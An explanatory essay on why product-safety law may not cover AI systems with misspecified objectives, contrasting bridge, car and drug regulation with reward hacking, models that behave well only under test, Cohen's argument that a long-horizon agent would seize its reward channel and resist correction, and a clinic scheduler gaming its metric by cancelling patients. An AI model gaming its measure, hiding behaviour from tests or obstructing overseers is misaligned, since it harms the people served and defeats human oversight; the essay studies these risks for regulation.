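# Why standard product-safety regulation may be insufficient for AI systems that pursue misspecified objectives

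## How product-safety law works and what a misspecified objective is

Product-safety regulation consists of the public rules that a product must meet before and after its sale, such as standards, approval, inspection and recall. Product liability is a maker's duty to compensate people harmed by a defective product. Together they cover most of the dangerous things that people buy or depend on, and legislators have begun to apply them to artificial intelligence (AI).

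Product-safety law may be a poor fit for one kind of AI failure. An AI system can run exactly as its makers built it, and perform well by its own measure, while pursuing a goal that neither the makers nor the users want. Such a goal is called a misspecified objective. Product-safety law developed around products that crack, leak, poison or catch fire, and lawyers and AI researchers disagree about how much of it applies to a product that works as built but pursues the wrong goal.

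### Rules before harm, compensation after it

Regulation and liability differ in when they act and who initiates them. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes regulation as working *ex ante*, before harm, through safety standards that a central authority writes and enforces. Liability works *ex post*, when an injured person sues and a court may order the maker to pay. A maker that expects to pay for injuries also has a reason, before anyone is hurt, to test its product and add any precaution that costs less than the damage it averts.

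American liability law developed in steps, most of them prompted by a new technology. In the nineteenth century, an injured person could usually sue only a seller with whom they had a contract. That changed with the car. In *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case, the court let a victim with no such contract sue the carmaker for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mass production then led to strict liability, under which a maker pays for harm regardless of how much care it took. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes in a customer's face because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The customer cannot see into the bottling plant and can hardly prove that anyone there was careless, while the company can test its bottles, keep records and spread the cost of injuries across its prices. Those reasons weigh less when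 the complaint is about a product's whole design rather than a single defective unit. In design cases, most American courts compare the design's risks with its benefits, so they again consider whether the maker took reasonable care.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) imposes strict liability by statute for defective products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, which brings most commercial AI within its scope. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. Compensation covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely professional,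 and the loss of private data. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for sale or use, nor put it into service. It is also not liable if it proves that the scientific knowledge of the day could not have revealed the defect.

The EU also regulates product safety through public law. Its General Product Safety Regulation, as summarised by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, defines a safe product as one that presents no risk, or only the minimum risk compatible with its use, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions. Applying this definition depends on someone being able to foresee those conditions.

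### A bridge, a car and a medicine

Safety rules are at their most numerical in bridge design. The designer estimates the loads the structure will carry and makes each part stronger than those loads require. California's *Bridge Design Specifications* (Caltrans, 2024) explain the older American method, in which the designer divides a part's nominal strength by a safety factor and checks that the total load stays below the result. The factor for structural steel in tension was 1.82, so a steel bar that would give way at 182 tonnes was allowed to carry at most 100.

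Engineers now multiply each load by a factor that is larger when the load is harder to predict. The factor is 1.25 for the weight of the structure's components and 1.75 for traffic. A part that should carry 100 tonnes of structure and 100 tonnes of traffic needs a strength of at least 300 tonnes, plus an allowance for steel that turns out weaker than its rating. The code writers calibrated these numbers on about 200 real bridges. They aimed for a reliability index of 3.5, which means the average margin between strength and load is 3.5 times the margin's standard deviation (its typical spread). If the margin follows a bell curve, the probability that load exceeds strength is roughly 1 in 4,300. The accuracy of this calculation depends on how well engineers know which loads to expect and how much those loads vary.

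Once a bridge opens to traffic, inspection takes over. The United States has had national inspection standards since 1971. Their main purpose, according to the Federal Highway Administration's guide *Questions and Answers on the National Bridge Inspection Standards*, is "to locate and evaluate existing bridge deficiencies". The original rule required trained inspectors to examine everything from the pilings to the deck slab at least once every two years, according to *Happy 50th Anniversary*, a history of the programme by Hartmann and Weingroff (2021). The states then had to report on each bridge and the repairs it needed.

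Carmakers in the United States certify their own products. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes standards for brakes, tyres, seat belts and much else, but it does not check that a model meets them before it goes on sale, as Canis (2021) explained to Congress in *Motor Vehicle Safety*. Instead, the manufacturer tests the car and certifies it with a label on the door jamb. Once cars are on sale, NHTSA buys a sample from dealers to test, collects complaints from drivers, and can order a recall. NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* (2026) counted 997 vehicle and equipment recalls in 2025, covering more than 29 million vehicles.

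The recall process is slow and incomplete. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives 18 months as the target for a full engineering analysis of a suspected defect, and the completion rate for recalls between 2010 and 2014 was 67%, which left about a third of the recalled vehicles unrepaired. Still, Canis cites an agency estimate that safety technologies associated with the standards saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts.

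Medicines face the strictest version of product-safety law, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a drug before anyone takes it. FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, explains that a developer must submit animal data, manufacturing information and a trial plan, and the agency then has 30 days to let the trial begin or impose a clinical hold. Phase 1 tests how much of the drug the body tolerates in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tests effectiveness and side effects in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 tests the drug in 300 to 3,000 people over one to four years and supplies most of the safety data. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25 to 30% the third, so only six or seven of every hundred that start get through all three.

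FDA's *Step 5*, a companion guide to monitoring, says that complete information about a drug's safety is impossible at the time of approval. The agency therefore keeps collecting reports of problems from doctors, companies and patients, and it can add warnings to the label or shut down a factory. Sharkey points out that lawsuits also reveal unknown hazards and give companies a reason to disclose them promptly, and the regulator can then use that information to tighten its requirements.

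### What the three regimes take for granted

The safety rules for bridges, cars and pills share several assumptions about how products go wrong, and regulators have already had to make exceptions to most of those assumptions.

One assumption behind product-safety law is that each failure does limited harm. When a car's brakes fail, the damage is mostly confined to the people in and around the car, and a court can put a price on it. Regulators can then tolerate some failures while they look for the cause, and makers can insure against them. Harm is harder to limit when millions of copies share one flaw. The recall of Takata airbags covered more than 63 million units, and nearly 16 million of them still awaited replacement by early 2021. Where a single accident could be enormous, lawmakers have sometimes removed the activity from ordinary product law. The European Union's product liability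 directive, for example, excludes nuclear accidents already covered by international liability conventions.

Testing and inspection also make sense only if faults leave traces that a competent examiner can find. For example, a crack can be measured, and a toxic drug raises the rate of illness among those who take it. This assumption holds imperfectly in medicine. Regulators approve drugs after fairly short studies of a few hundred or a few thousand people, and a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 will usually go undetected in a trial of 3,000. Regulators therefore keep looking for harms after approval. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, call the later discovery of new harms "part of the normal, natural history of approved drugs".

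People drafting these rules did not have to worry that a product would behave differently when tested, because steel behaves the same way in a test rig as in a bridge. Regulators do guard against manufacturers who might prepare specially for a test or inspection. NHTSA buys its test cars from dealers, as any customer would, and FDA inspectors may arrive at a factory without notice. These precautions would do little against a product that could itself tell a test from ordinary use.

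That possibility is older than today's AI systems. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, describes how the researcher Charles Ofria was evolving self-copying digital organisms and wanted to remove any mutation that made them copy faster. He set his system to pause at each mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and delete the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they met those inputs. This happened without anyone intending it, because the filter favoured organisms that copied slowly under test, including those that copied slowly only there.

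In most product law, danger begins with use. Korzekwa gives the example of a faulty brake line, which poses little risk to the public until the car is on public roads. The European exemption for products that never reached the market or entered service follows the same logic. Drug law departs furthest from this logic, because an untested compound can kill a trial volunteer years before anyone sells it. The FDA's control therefore starts with the application to run a trial. Even so, the trigger for that control is the first planned dose in a human, a step the developer knowingly chooses to take.

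The last assumption is that small failures will happen before large ones and that people will learn from them. This is sometimes true. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in November 1940, four months after it opened, and engineers learned from a failure that killed only a dog. But the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River had stood for 39 years when, on 15 December 1967, a single bar in a suspension chain fractured at a defect 0.1 inches deep and 46 people died. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) explains that the structure had no redundancy, so the loss of one small part brought down the whole bridge. Congress called for national inspection standards the following year. The first federal report under the replacement programme, in November 1971, classed 88,900 of the country's 563,500 highway bridges as critically deficient. The inspection regime was a response to disaster, but it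 could still do some good because bridges fail one at a time, which gave the country the chance to examine the rest after losing one.

### What a misspecified objective is

A misspecified objective is a goal, given to a system or learned by it, that differs from what the system's makers or users want. In machine learning, engineers seldom write out a system's behaviour step by step. They choose a score, called an objective function or reward, and run a training procedure that adjusts the system until the score is high. If the score leaves out something that matters, the procedure does not correct the omission. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a system that maximises the wrong score will do damage however well it learns and however much data it has. More data and better training, the usual remedies for poor performance, therefore do not solve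 this problem.

The simplest way to misspecify an objective is to write it badly. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot whose only reward is for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its objective gives no weight to anything but the box. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but listing everything else the robot should avoid disturbing may not be feasible. Broader penalties cause other problems. A robot penalised for any change in its surroundings would resist changes that other people make or that would have happened anyway. A robot penalised for its power to influence the room might smash the vase immediately, because it would then no longer have the option of smashing it later.

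An AI system can also go wrong because of its training signal, when the people training it know what they want but the reward measures it imperfectly. Korzekwa describes a simulated robot that was trained with human feedback to grasp objects. It learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the evaluators, so they rewarded it. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes and disables its own vision. They class reward hacking together with badly written goals, and the distinction is blurry. For someone investigating an accident, the difference is mostly whether to look for the fault in the specification or in the process that assigned rewards.

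The hardest case to spot is a goal learned in training that carries over wrongly to new situations. Even if the training signal is right in every case the system meets, the system may learn a different goal that happens to match the intended one throughout training. Korzekwa gives the example of a programmer who evolved programs to classify images and got suspiciously good results within an hour or so. The images came from two databases, one slower to respond than the other, and the programs had learned to time the response. This would not have worked if all the images had come from one database. The anecdote comes from a post on a programmers' forum, and the programs learned more a shortcut than a goal. Korzekwa infers that a sufficiently advanced system could acquire goals in the same way, and that these goals could produce good behaviour throughout training but diverge from what the makers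 want once the surroundings change.

Many AI accidents have nothing to do with wrong objectives. A cleaning robot with the right objective but too little experience might try a wet mop on an electrical socket. Amodei and colleagues classify such learning errors separately, and better training does help with them.

### How it differs from a malfunction

In a malfunction, a part fails to do its job, as the bar in the Silver Bridge failed to hold. The design tells an inspector what the part should do, and the repair makes it do that again. A system with a misspecified objective has no such part to repair. Greater capability can also make it less safe. A more dependable brake is safer, but a system that is better at raising its score will find more ways to score high without producing a good result. Amodei and colleagues expected the problem to grow as agents became more sophisticated. They also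 expected it to grow as agents gained autonomy, since a person can refuse the advice of a system that only makes recommendations.

Suppose a clinic buys an AI scheduler and instructs it to cut the rate of missed appointments. Patients miss 100 of every 1,000 bookings, or 10%. The scheduler has learned to predict who will miss an appointment, and it has authority to cancel bookings. It cancels 150 risky ones. Sixty of those patients would have missed their appointments, but the other 90 would have come, and they lose their care. Patients miss 40 of the remaining 850 bookings, so the rate drops to 4.7%.

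The scheduler could have sent reminders instead. If reminders persuaded half of the absentees to attend, the figures would compare as follows.

| Policy | Bookings kept | Missed | Missed rate | Patients seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 900 |
| Reminders that work on half of absentees | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 950 |
| Cancelling 150 risky bookings | 850 | 40 | 4.7% | 810 |

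Cancelling scores slightly better than reminders on the clinic's chosen measure, but the clinic sees 140 fewer patients. The measure also gives the scheduler no reason to stop at 150, because removing a booking lowers the expected rate whenever that patient's chance of missing is above the current average. Once the average is 4.7%, cancelling a patient with a 6% chance of missing lowers the rate further, even though 94 of every 100 such patients would have come.

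Nothing has broken, and the predictions are good. Of the cancelled patients, 40% would have stayed away, four times the share among patients in general. A malfunction, such as a software bug that cancelled 150 bookings at random, would on average affect 15 patients who would have missed their appointments and 135 who would have come, and the missed-appointment rate would stay at 10%. The bug would harm more people than the wrong objective does, but the clinic would have complaints and no improvement, and the supplier would know what to fix.

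The clinic wanted to see more patients but asked for a lower missed rate, so the written goal was wrong. The other two routes could lead to the same behaviour. If managers trained the scheduler on their own approval of a weekly report that showed only the missed rate, the training signal would be at fault. Or they might correctly reward it for the number of patients seen, but train it during months when a long waiting list filled every cancelled slot immediately. Cancelling risky bookings would have been right during those months, but a scheduler that had learned to pursue cancellation for its own sake would continue after the waiting list ran out.

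Most of the assumptions behind product-safety law hold reasonably well in this clinic. The harm is modest, it starts only when the scheduler goes into use, and the scheduler behaves the same way under test. But the law also assumes that checking the product will expose the fault, and here the usual checks would miss it. The scheduler would pass an acceptance test against the purchase contract, a code inspection would find no defects, and a monitoring report on missed appointments would show success. The clinic could still discover the fault by counting the patients it sees, because in this case the number of patients seen, which it wants to increase, is as easy to count as the missed appointments it asked the scheduler to reduce.

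## The view that product-safety rules cannot handle systems with wrong goals

The clinic could find its mistake by counting the patients it saw, because the scheduler had no way to interfere with the count and no reason to try. Some AI researchers argue that more capable systems would have both a way and a reason to interfere with such checks. Such a system could recognise an inspection and behave well until it ended, or do damage before anyone had approved it for sale. If these researchers are right, rules that rely on checking a finished product would fail even if regulators wrote them well and enforced them strictly.

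### Build, evaluate, deploy

In what Korzekwa calls the "product safety model", a developer builds a system, someone evaluates it, and it then goes either back for more work or into use. His example comes from a 2022 US Department of Defense report on responsible AI, where a diagram places formal evaluation after acquisition and development. He says this sequence suits most technologies but cannot prevent the major risks of advanced AI.

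His first reason is that nobody can yet reliably tell from a finished system how it will behave in use. One of his examples is the digital organisms that stopped copying under test. Another is a circuit that an evolutionary algorithm designed on a real circuit board. It produced the required output, but the researchers could not work out how. When they swapped its transistors for nominally identical ones, the output frequency changed by as much as 30%, and a simulation of the circuit did not oscillate at all. Unlike a bridge inspector, the researchers did not know what each part contributed, so they could not predict how the circuit would respond to a change in conditions.

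Korzekwa also argues that an AI system can do serious harm during development. It may have access to the internet, or to staff it can persuade to help it, and spreading between computers takes little intelligence. The Morris worm of 1988 could not plan, yet within 24 hours it had reached an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. An approval step at the end of development comes too late to prevent such harm. Product-safety rules protect people by giving influence only to products that have passed a check, but Korzekwa worries that an AI system will acquire influence that nobody gave it.

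His examples come mostly from small research systems that hurt no one. They are good evidence that training can produce behaviour that tests miss. The claim that such behaviour could be catastrophic is an extrapolation to much more capable systems.

Korzekwa writes that rules resembling product safety may be useful alongside others, especially early on while regulators are still learning, and that he is "not at all an expert on real product safety regulations". Actual regimes do more than his three-step sequence suggests, as the FDA's control over human trials and NHTSA's recalls show. His argument is therefore strongest against a regime that relies on a single check just before release, and applies only partly to one that also regulates development. He recommends no alternative, but says that any policy should treat verification as an unsolved problem and assume that the risk to the public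 begins during development.

### Why a far-sighted agent gains from taking control

Korzekwa explains only briefly why a system would hide its behaviour or resist control. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell give a fuller explanation in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), a three-page article in *Science*. They are most concerned with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose the actions that earn it more reward. Their proposal covers a wider class, long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they predict will better serve a given goal over a long period.

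Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the reasoning in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. An agent's reward reaches it by some physical route, such as a person pressing a button or a computer recording a score. People control that route and may at some point withhold the reward. An agent that is good at learning about the world will discover this. If it chooses its actions purely to maximise reward over a long future, it does better by taking over the route than by continuing to earn reward through work, as long as it has a reasonable chance of succeeding. Somebody might still interrupt the reward afterwards, and the agent can always make that slightly less likely by spending more energy, but can never rule it out. Cohen concludes that such an agent would probably take control of human infrastructure and, as a side effect, probably cause human extinction.

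An agent that plans further ahead can gain much more from a takeover. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward a day and expects its operators to switch it off after 30 days. If it plans only 30 days ahead, even a takeover certain to succeed would add nothing to the 30 units it will get anyway. If it plans ten years ahead, a successful takeover is worth about 3,650 units. The attempt then has the higher expected reward whenever its chance of success is above 30 in 3,650, or about 0.8%, even if failure would leave the agent with nothing.

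Cohen explicitly assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and that it gathers information whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. He also assumes that the agent can experiment with its own inputs without too great a downside, that a takeover is possible, and that the agent does not rule out in advance that interfering with the source of its reward would count as success.

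That last assumption is the most open to dispute. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that fed them whatever experiences they chose. Cohen agrees that the assumption is much less plausible for humans, and says nobody understands the brain well enough to explain the difference. He replies that reinforcement learning exists to make an agent choose whatever maximises reward, and that an agent will perform better in a complicated world if it considers different explanations of where reward comes from. This may be true of the most capable agents possible, but a system that developers actually train could turn out more like a person and pursue the things that earned it reward rather than the reward itself.

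It is also unclear how closely today's models resemble the agent in the argument. Cohen described the chatbots of 2024 as technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones that got most of their ability from imitating human text. He considers pure imitation of humans much safer, because a good imitator chooses actions only about as competently as the person it imitates.

OpenAI's o3 went through a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at improving its capabilities. According to a comment in the online discussion *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a common reaction to o3's reasoning at the end of that stage was that the model was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and therefore less worrying. An episode is one self-contained run of a task. A system that cares only about the current episode has no reason to protect its reward after the episode ends.

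Cohen has proposed a design that relies on this fact. In his Boxed Myopic AI, the agent and its user work in a sealed room, and pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode. Nothing that happens outside can affect the reward the agent is trying to maximise. He concedes that the design would be inconvenient for many commercial uses.

Training might also produce motives other than short-sighted reward-seeking. Redwood Research's essay *Fitness-Seekers* includes the case of an AI that wants to be deployed, whatever its reward, a motive that would extend beyond a single episode. Researchers also cannot tell which motive a model has just by watching it work. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that a model pursuing the grader's approval and a model pursuing the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended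 behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, an account of the same work by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), gives the earlier example of an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

Nobody has shown that current models maximise reward over long periods. Cohen answers that his proposal concerns agents capable of escaping human control, and that governments must regulate before such agents exist.

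### A test that is either dangerous or uninformative

CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, describes the difficulty a regulator would face in testing such an agent. To learn whether it would escape human control if it had the opportunity, testers apparently have to give it the opportunity. If the opportunity is real, the test itself may cause the disaster. If it is not real and the agent can tell, even a dangerous agent would behave well, because it has to pass the test to reach the outside world. A carmaker can crash a car into a concrete block without endangering anyone on the road, but no equally safe experiment exists for an agent that could actually take control.

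Testers could try to avoid this problem by deceiving the agent: running it in a simulation, letting it believe that its actions have real effects, and shutting it down if it tries to escape. Cohen accepts that this would work on an agent that was deceived, but objects that it "might work until it doesn't". Researchers could spend years and publish hundreds of papers showing that the technique worked on the most advanced agents of the day, and none of those results would apply to the first agent that recognised the simulation.

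The argument applies much more to passed tests than to failed ones. If an agent tries to escape from a simulation, its developer learns something important and can act on it. Stuart Russell relies on such evidence himself. The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026) reports that he told a conference in Paris that AI systems' behaviour and test results should be prompting policymakers to act. Tests can therefore justify keeping a system off the market, but if Cohen and colleagues are right, they cannot justify releasing a sufficiently capable one. How soon this becomes a practical problem depends on how well models can recognise a test, which is an empirical question.

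### Why good results from a weaker system may not carry over

Regulators might instead test systems too weak to take over anything and apply the results to stronger systems with the same objective. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem suggesting that this is unsafe. The theorem does not require the system to deceive anyone or to know that it is being tested.

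In the model, a person cares about several features of the world, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The person gives a robot an objective, called a proxy, that counts only some of the features. The robot then keeps improving its proxy score for as long as it can.

Suppose, for example, that two goods, *a* and *b*, share ten units of a resource, so *a* + *b* = 10. Their true value to the person is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The proxy counts only *a*.

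| *a* (the proxy score) | *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

A robot that starts at *a* = 2 and reaches 5 achieves the best possible result. A stronger robot that reaches 8 undoes all the improvement, and one that reaches 9.99 makes the result much worse, because the true value falls without limit as *b* approaches zero. The objective was equally incomplete in all three cases, but someone who tested only the weakest robot would have seen the score and the true value rise together.

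The theorem gives the exact conditions for this to happen. For every level of value, however low, the achievable states of the world worth at least that much must form a compact set, which here means that the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch off to infinity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the condition as meaning that changing the world too much in any direction makes the result either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push the true value down to any given level or below it, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. If it fails, the robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while the true value keeps returning to a fixed level.

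The main step of the proof is short. Among all the achievable states worth at least the chosen level, one has the highest proxy score. Starting from that state, the robot can always score higher by reducing an omitted feature and spending what it saves on a counted one. The new state must be worth less than the chosen level, because otherwise the first state would not have had the highest score. In the example, the highest *a* compatible with a value of 2.20 is 9, and every state beyond it is worse. (The example takes the theorem's exact form if each good is measured by its logarithm, since ln *b* can fall indefinitely.)

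The paper's example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they give the system only the first two, which are easier to measure. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two of the four features the designers choose.

Real systems may not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires that an omitted feature can fall a long way, which law or circumstance may prevent. If a rule kept *b* from falling below 3, the robot would have to stop at *a* = 7, where the value is 3.04, still higher than at the start. With a floor of 1, the value would be 2.20, which is lower than at the start but not catastrophic. The theorem also assumes that the robot raises its score as far as it can, whereas many real systems stop well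 short of that. Finally, it concerns objectives that omit features, so it does not directly cover an objective that includes every feature but gives some the wrong weight.

The assumption of a fixed objective matters most in practice, because companies constantly revise their systems. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider this case. If a person reviewed the robot each time *a* rose by one unit, they would see the value climb to 3.22 and then slip to 3.18 at *a* = 6, and could stop it there with little lost. But if *a* went from 2 to 9.99 between two reviews, the next review would come after the damage. Their guarantee that regular updates bring improvement therefore holds only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react. The robot must also not waste resources. Without that condition, the only way to be sure of avoiding a loss is to switch it off immediately.

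Another remedy is to stop the robot from changing any feature its objective omits. Any rise in the proxy score is then a real gain. But the omitted features are probably numerous and mostly unknown, so the designer would have to protect things nobody has listed. In theory, combining this restriction with regular updates leads to the best achievable state.

Regular updates also depend on the robot not obstructing the person who wants to change its objective. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to obstruct that person. If they are right, updates would work for weaker systems but fail for more capable ones, where they are most needed.

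Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, doubt that engineers will learn to write complete objectives. They compare an AI system's objective to a commercial contract, which cannot provide for every eventuality however skilled the lawyers are, and conclude that misspecification is "fundamental and not merely the result of poor engineering".

Given the theorem, a product's good record at one level of capability is little evidence that a more capable version with the same incomplete objective will be safe. Automatically extending the product's approval to each upgrade would therefore be hard to defend. The theorem cannot be used to predict how much harm any particular product will do.

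### A ban, or proof of safety first

If some agents cannot be tested safely, a regulator has no sound basis for approving them. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Because the prohibition applies to building rather than selling, it would also address harm during development. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that some of these agents might be perfectly benign, or even "magnificent", but that nobody yet knows how to identify or make them. He would relax the rule as the science improved.

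Such a ban needs a threshold. Cohen would put the definition of a long-term planning agent into law, list the capabilities that would let an agent escape control, and estimate the resources and type of training that could produce them. Systems trained with too little computing power to be dangerous would be exempt, as would pure imitators of human behaviour. He calls computing power a crude measure. The cut-off he mentions is ten to the power of "20 something" operations, or perhaps "30 something", a range too wide to be of much use as a threshold. Osogami's *Position* (2025) also objects that a limit on training computation would miss agents that get their abilities mainly from computation performed while they are running.

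The definition has its own weakness, because it covers only algorithms *designed* to make long-term plans. A developer could say it had designed a general assistant. If the assistant accidentally picked up a long-range goal in training, as Korzekwa fears, it might be dangerous and still fall outside the ban.

Cohen admits that the ban would catch some harmless systems. He doubts that anyone can draw a tight boundary soon, and he thinks the danger is too great to wait for one. This is a reasonable argument for accepting some error. Its strength depends on how many useful systems the ban would stop, and he gives no estimate.

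Russell's own proposal is closer to existing law. In July 2023, he testified in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) that providers should have to show that their systems meet specified safety criteria before deploying or selling them. "If that's not possible, so be it," he added. He repeated the principle that December in his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) to a Senate forum, and pointed out that nuclear power, aviation and medicines are already regulated this way. American car regulation works differently, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under Russell's rule, a regulator could refuse an AI system whose provider had not shown that it met the criteria, even if the regulator had found no fault in it.

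*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) also calls for compulsory risk assessments, including some that place the burden of proof on developers.

It is hard to specify what a developer must prove. Russell concedes that "safe" is too general and ill-defined to serve as a legal requirement. As a minimum, he would have developers prove that a system will not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. He would also require a reliable way to shut down every copy. He says a system could meet all these requirements and still do harm. In the July testimony, he acknowledged that nobody could yet write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence.

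*Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on managing the risks of advanced AI, proposes a more precise standard. A regulator would set a maximum acceptable level for each major risk, and developers would have to present evidence that their activities stay below it. The evidence could include technical results, security practices and emergency plans. A numerical limit is easier to enforce than a demand for safety. But the developer would still need a credible way to estimate the chance that an agent will try to take control, and the testing dilemma applies to that estimate too.

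Russell still holds this position. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Russell objected that extra time guarantees nothing, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report of his remarks to the *Guardian*. He said that a new aircraft enters service only after it has passed all its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year.

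Aviation authorities can require proof of safety because they know which tests an aircraft has to pass. Nobody has an equivalent set of tests for the goals of a highly capable AI agent. Until someone develops one, a strict duty to prove safety would keep such agents off the market, much as a ban would. If the duty applied only at release, companies could still build the agents and use them internally.

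## The view that existing safety regimes can be adapted

Product-safety regulators have long dealt with products that work as designed and still hurt people. A correctly made drug can damage a patient's liver, and low sun can blind a car's working camera. Engineers and regulators have methods for finding such harms before sale and for changing or withdrawing a product afterwards. Supporters of adaptation see a misspecified objective as a new cause of the same kind of harm, and they would extend the existing methods before turning to the ban that Cohen and colleagues propose.

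### Hazards without a fault

Carmakers have one international standard, ISO 26262, for electronic systems that malfunction, and another, ISO 21448 (*Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022), for hazards that arise when nothing malfunctions. For example, an emergency-braking system might mistake a metal sign for a stopped lorry and brake hard in fast traffic because its design was inadequate for that scene, even though no part had failed. ISO 21448 also covers hazards from an incomplete specification, a problem close to that of a misspecified objective.

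Engineers who follow the standard first describe what the function should do and where it will operate. They work out what harm it could do there and which circumstances, or "triggering conditions", could lead to that harm. They test the dangerous situations they have identified, and change the design or restrict the function's use until the remaining risk is acceptable. Then they look for dangerous situations they missed, using road trials, simulation and reports from cars in service.

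A team that applied this method to the clinic's scheduler might well have caught the mistake. They would have asked whom the scheduler could hurt while successfully lowering the missed-appointment rate, and one answer is patients who would have come but whose bookings it cancelled. They would have treated the 90 such cancellations in the example as a hazard even if the rate improved.

Finding unknown hazards takes a great deal of testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. At a rate of *r* deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in *m* miles is about e^(−*rm*), which falls to 5% when *rm* reaches 3. A hundred cars driving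 day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Even then, the result would hold only if the roads used later resembled the test roads and the software stayed the same.

Carmakers can partly address this difficulty by limiting where and when their cars drive. A robotaxi company can keep its cars to mapped streets in one city and take them off the road in snow. A general-purpose AI model has no such boundary. It might draft a letter, administer a server and negotiate with a supplier in one afternoon, and nobody can list all the situations it will encounter.

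Narrowing the environment would not help with the kind of agent that worries Cohen. A triggering condition for a car, such as low sun blinding a camera, has the same effect whether or not an engineer is watching. But if a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the triggering condition for its bad behaviour is the absence of a test, which testers could reproduce only by deceiving the system. ISO 21448 does not address this problem because it has not arisen with cars.

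### A written argument for safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It suits technologies that vary too much for a regulator to write detailed rules. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Each operator has to explain what could go wrong on its own installation and why its precautions are adequate.

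UL 4600, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, applies this approach to autonomous products, especially self-driving cars. The developer states its safety claims, gives the reasoning and evidence for each, and shows that it has considered a long list of hazards and common mistakes. An independent assessor then reviews the argument. The standard does not prescribe which sensors or algorithms to use, or how many test miles to drive.

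The developer must also choose measurements that would expose a false claim once the product is in service. Suppose the developer claims in the safety case that a car will almost always stay at least 1.5 metres from cyclists. The developer could count how often its cars come closer. If the count is higher than predicted, the claim is wrong, even if no cyclist has been hurt. This monitoring largely answers Korzekwa's objection to relying on a single check before release, at least for faults that show up in the chosen measurements.

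A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because the type had flown for decades. An AI developer eager to release a model would be similarly tempted to assume that the model is safe.

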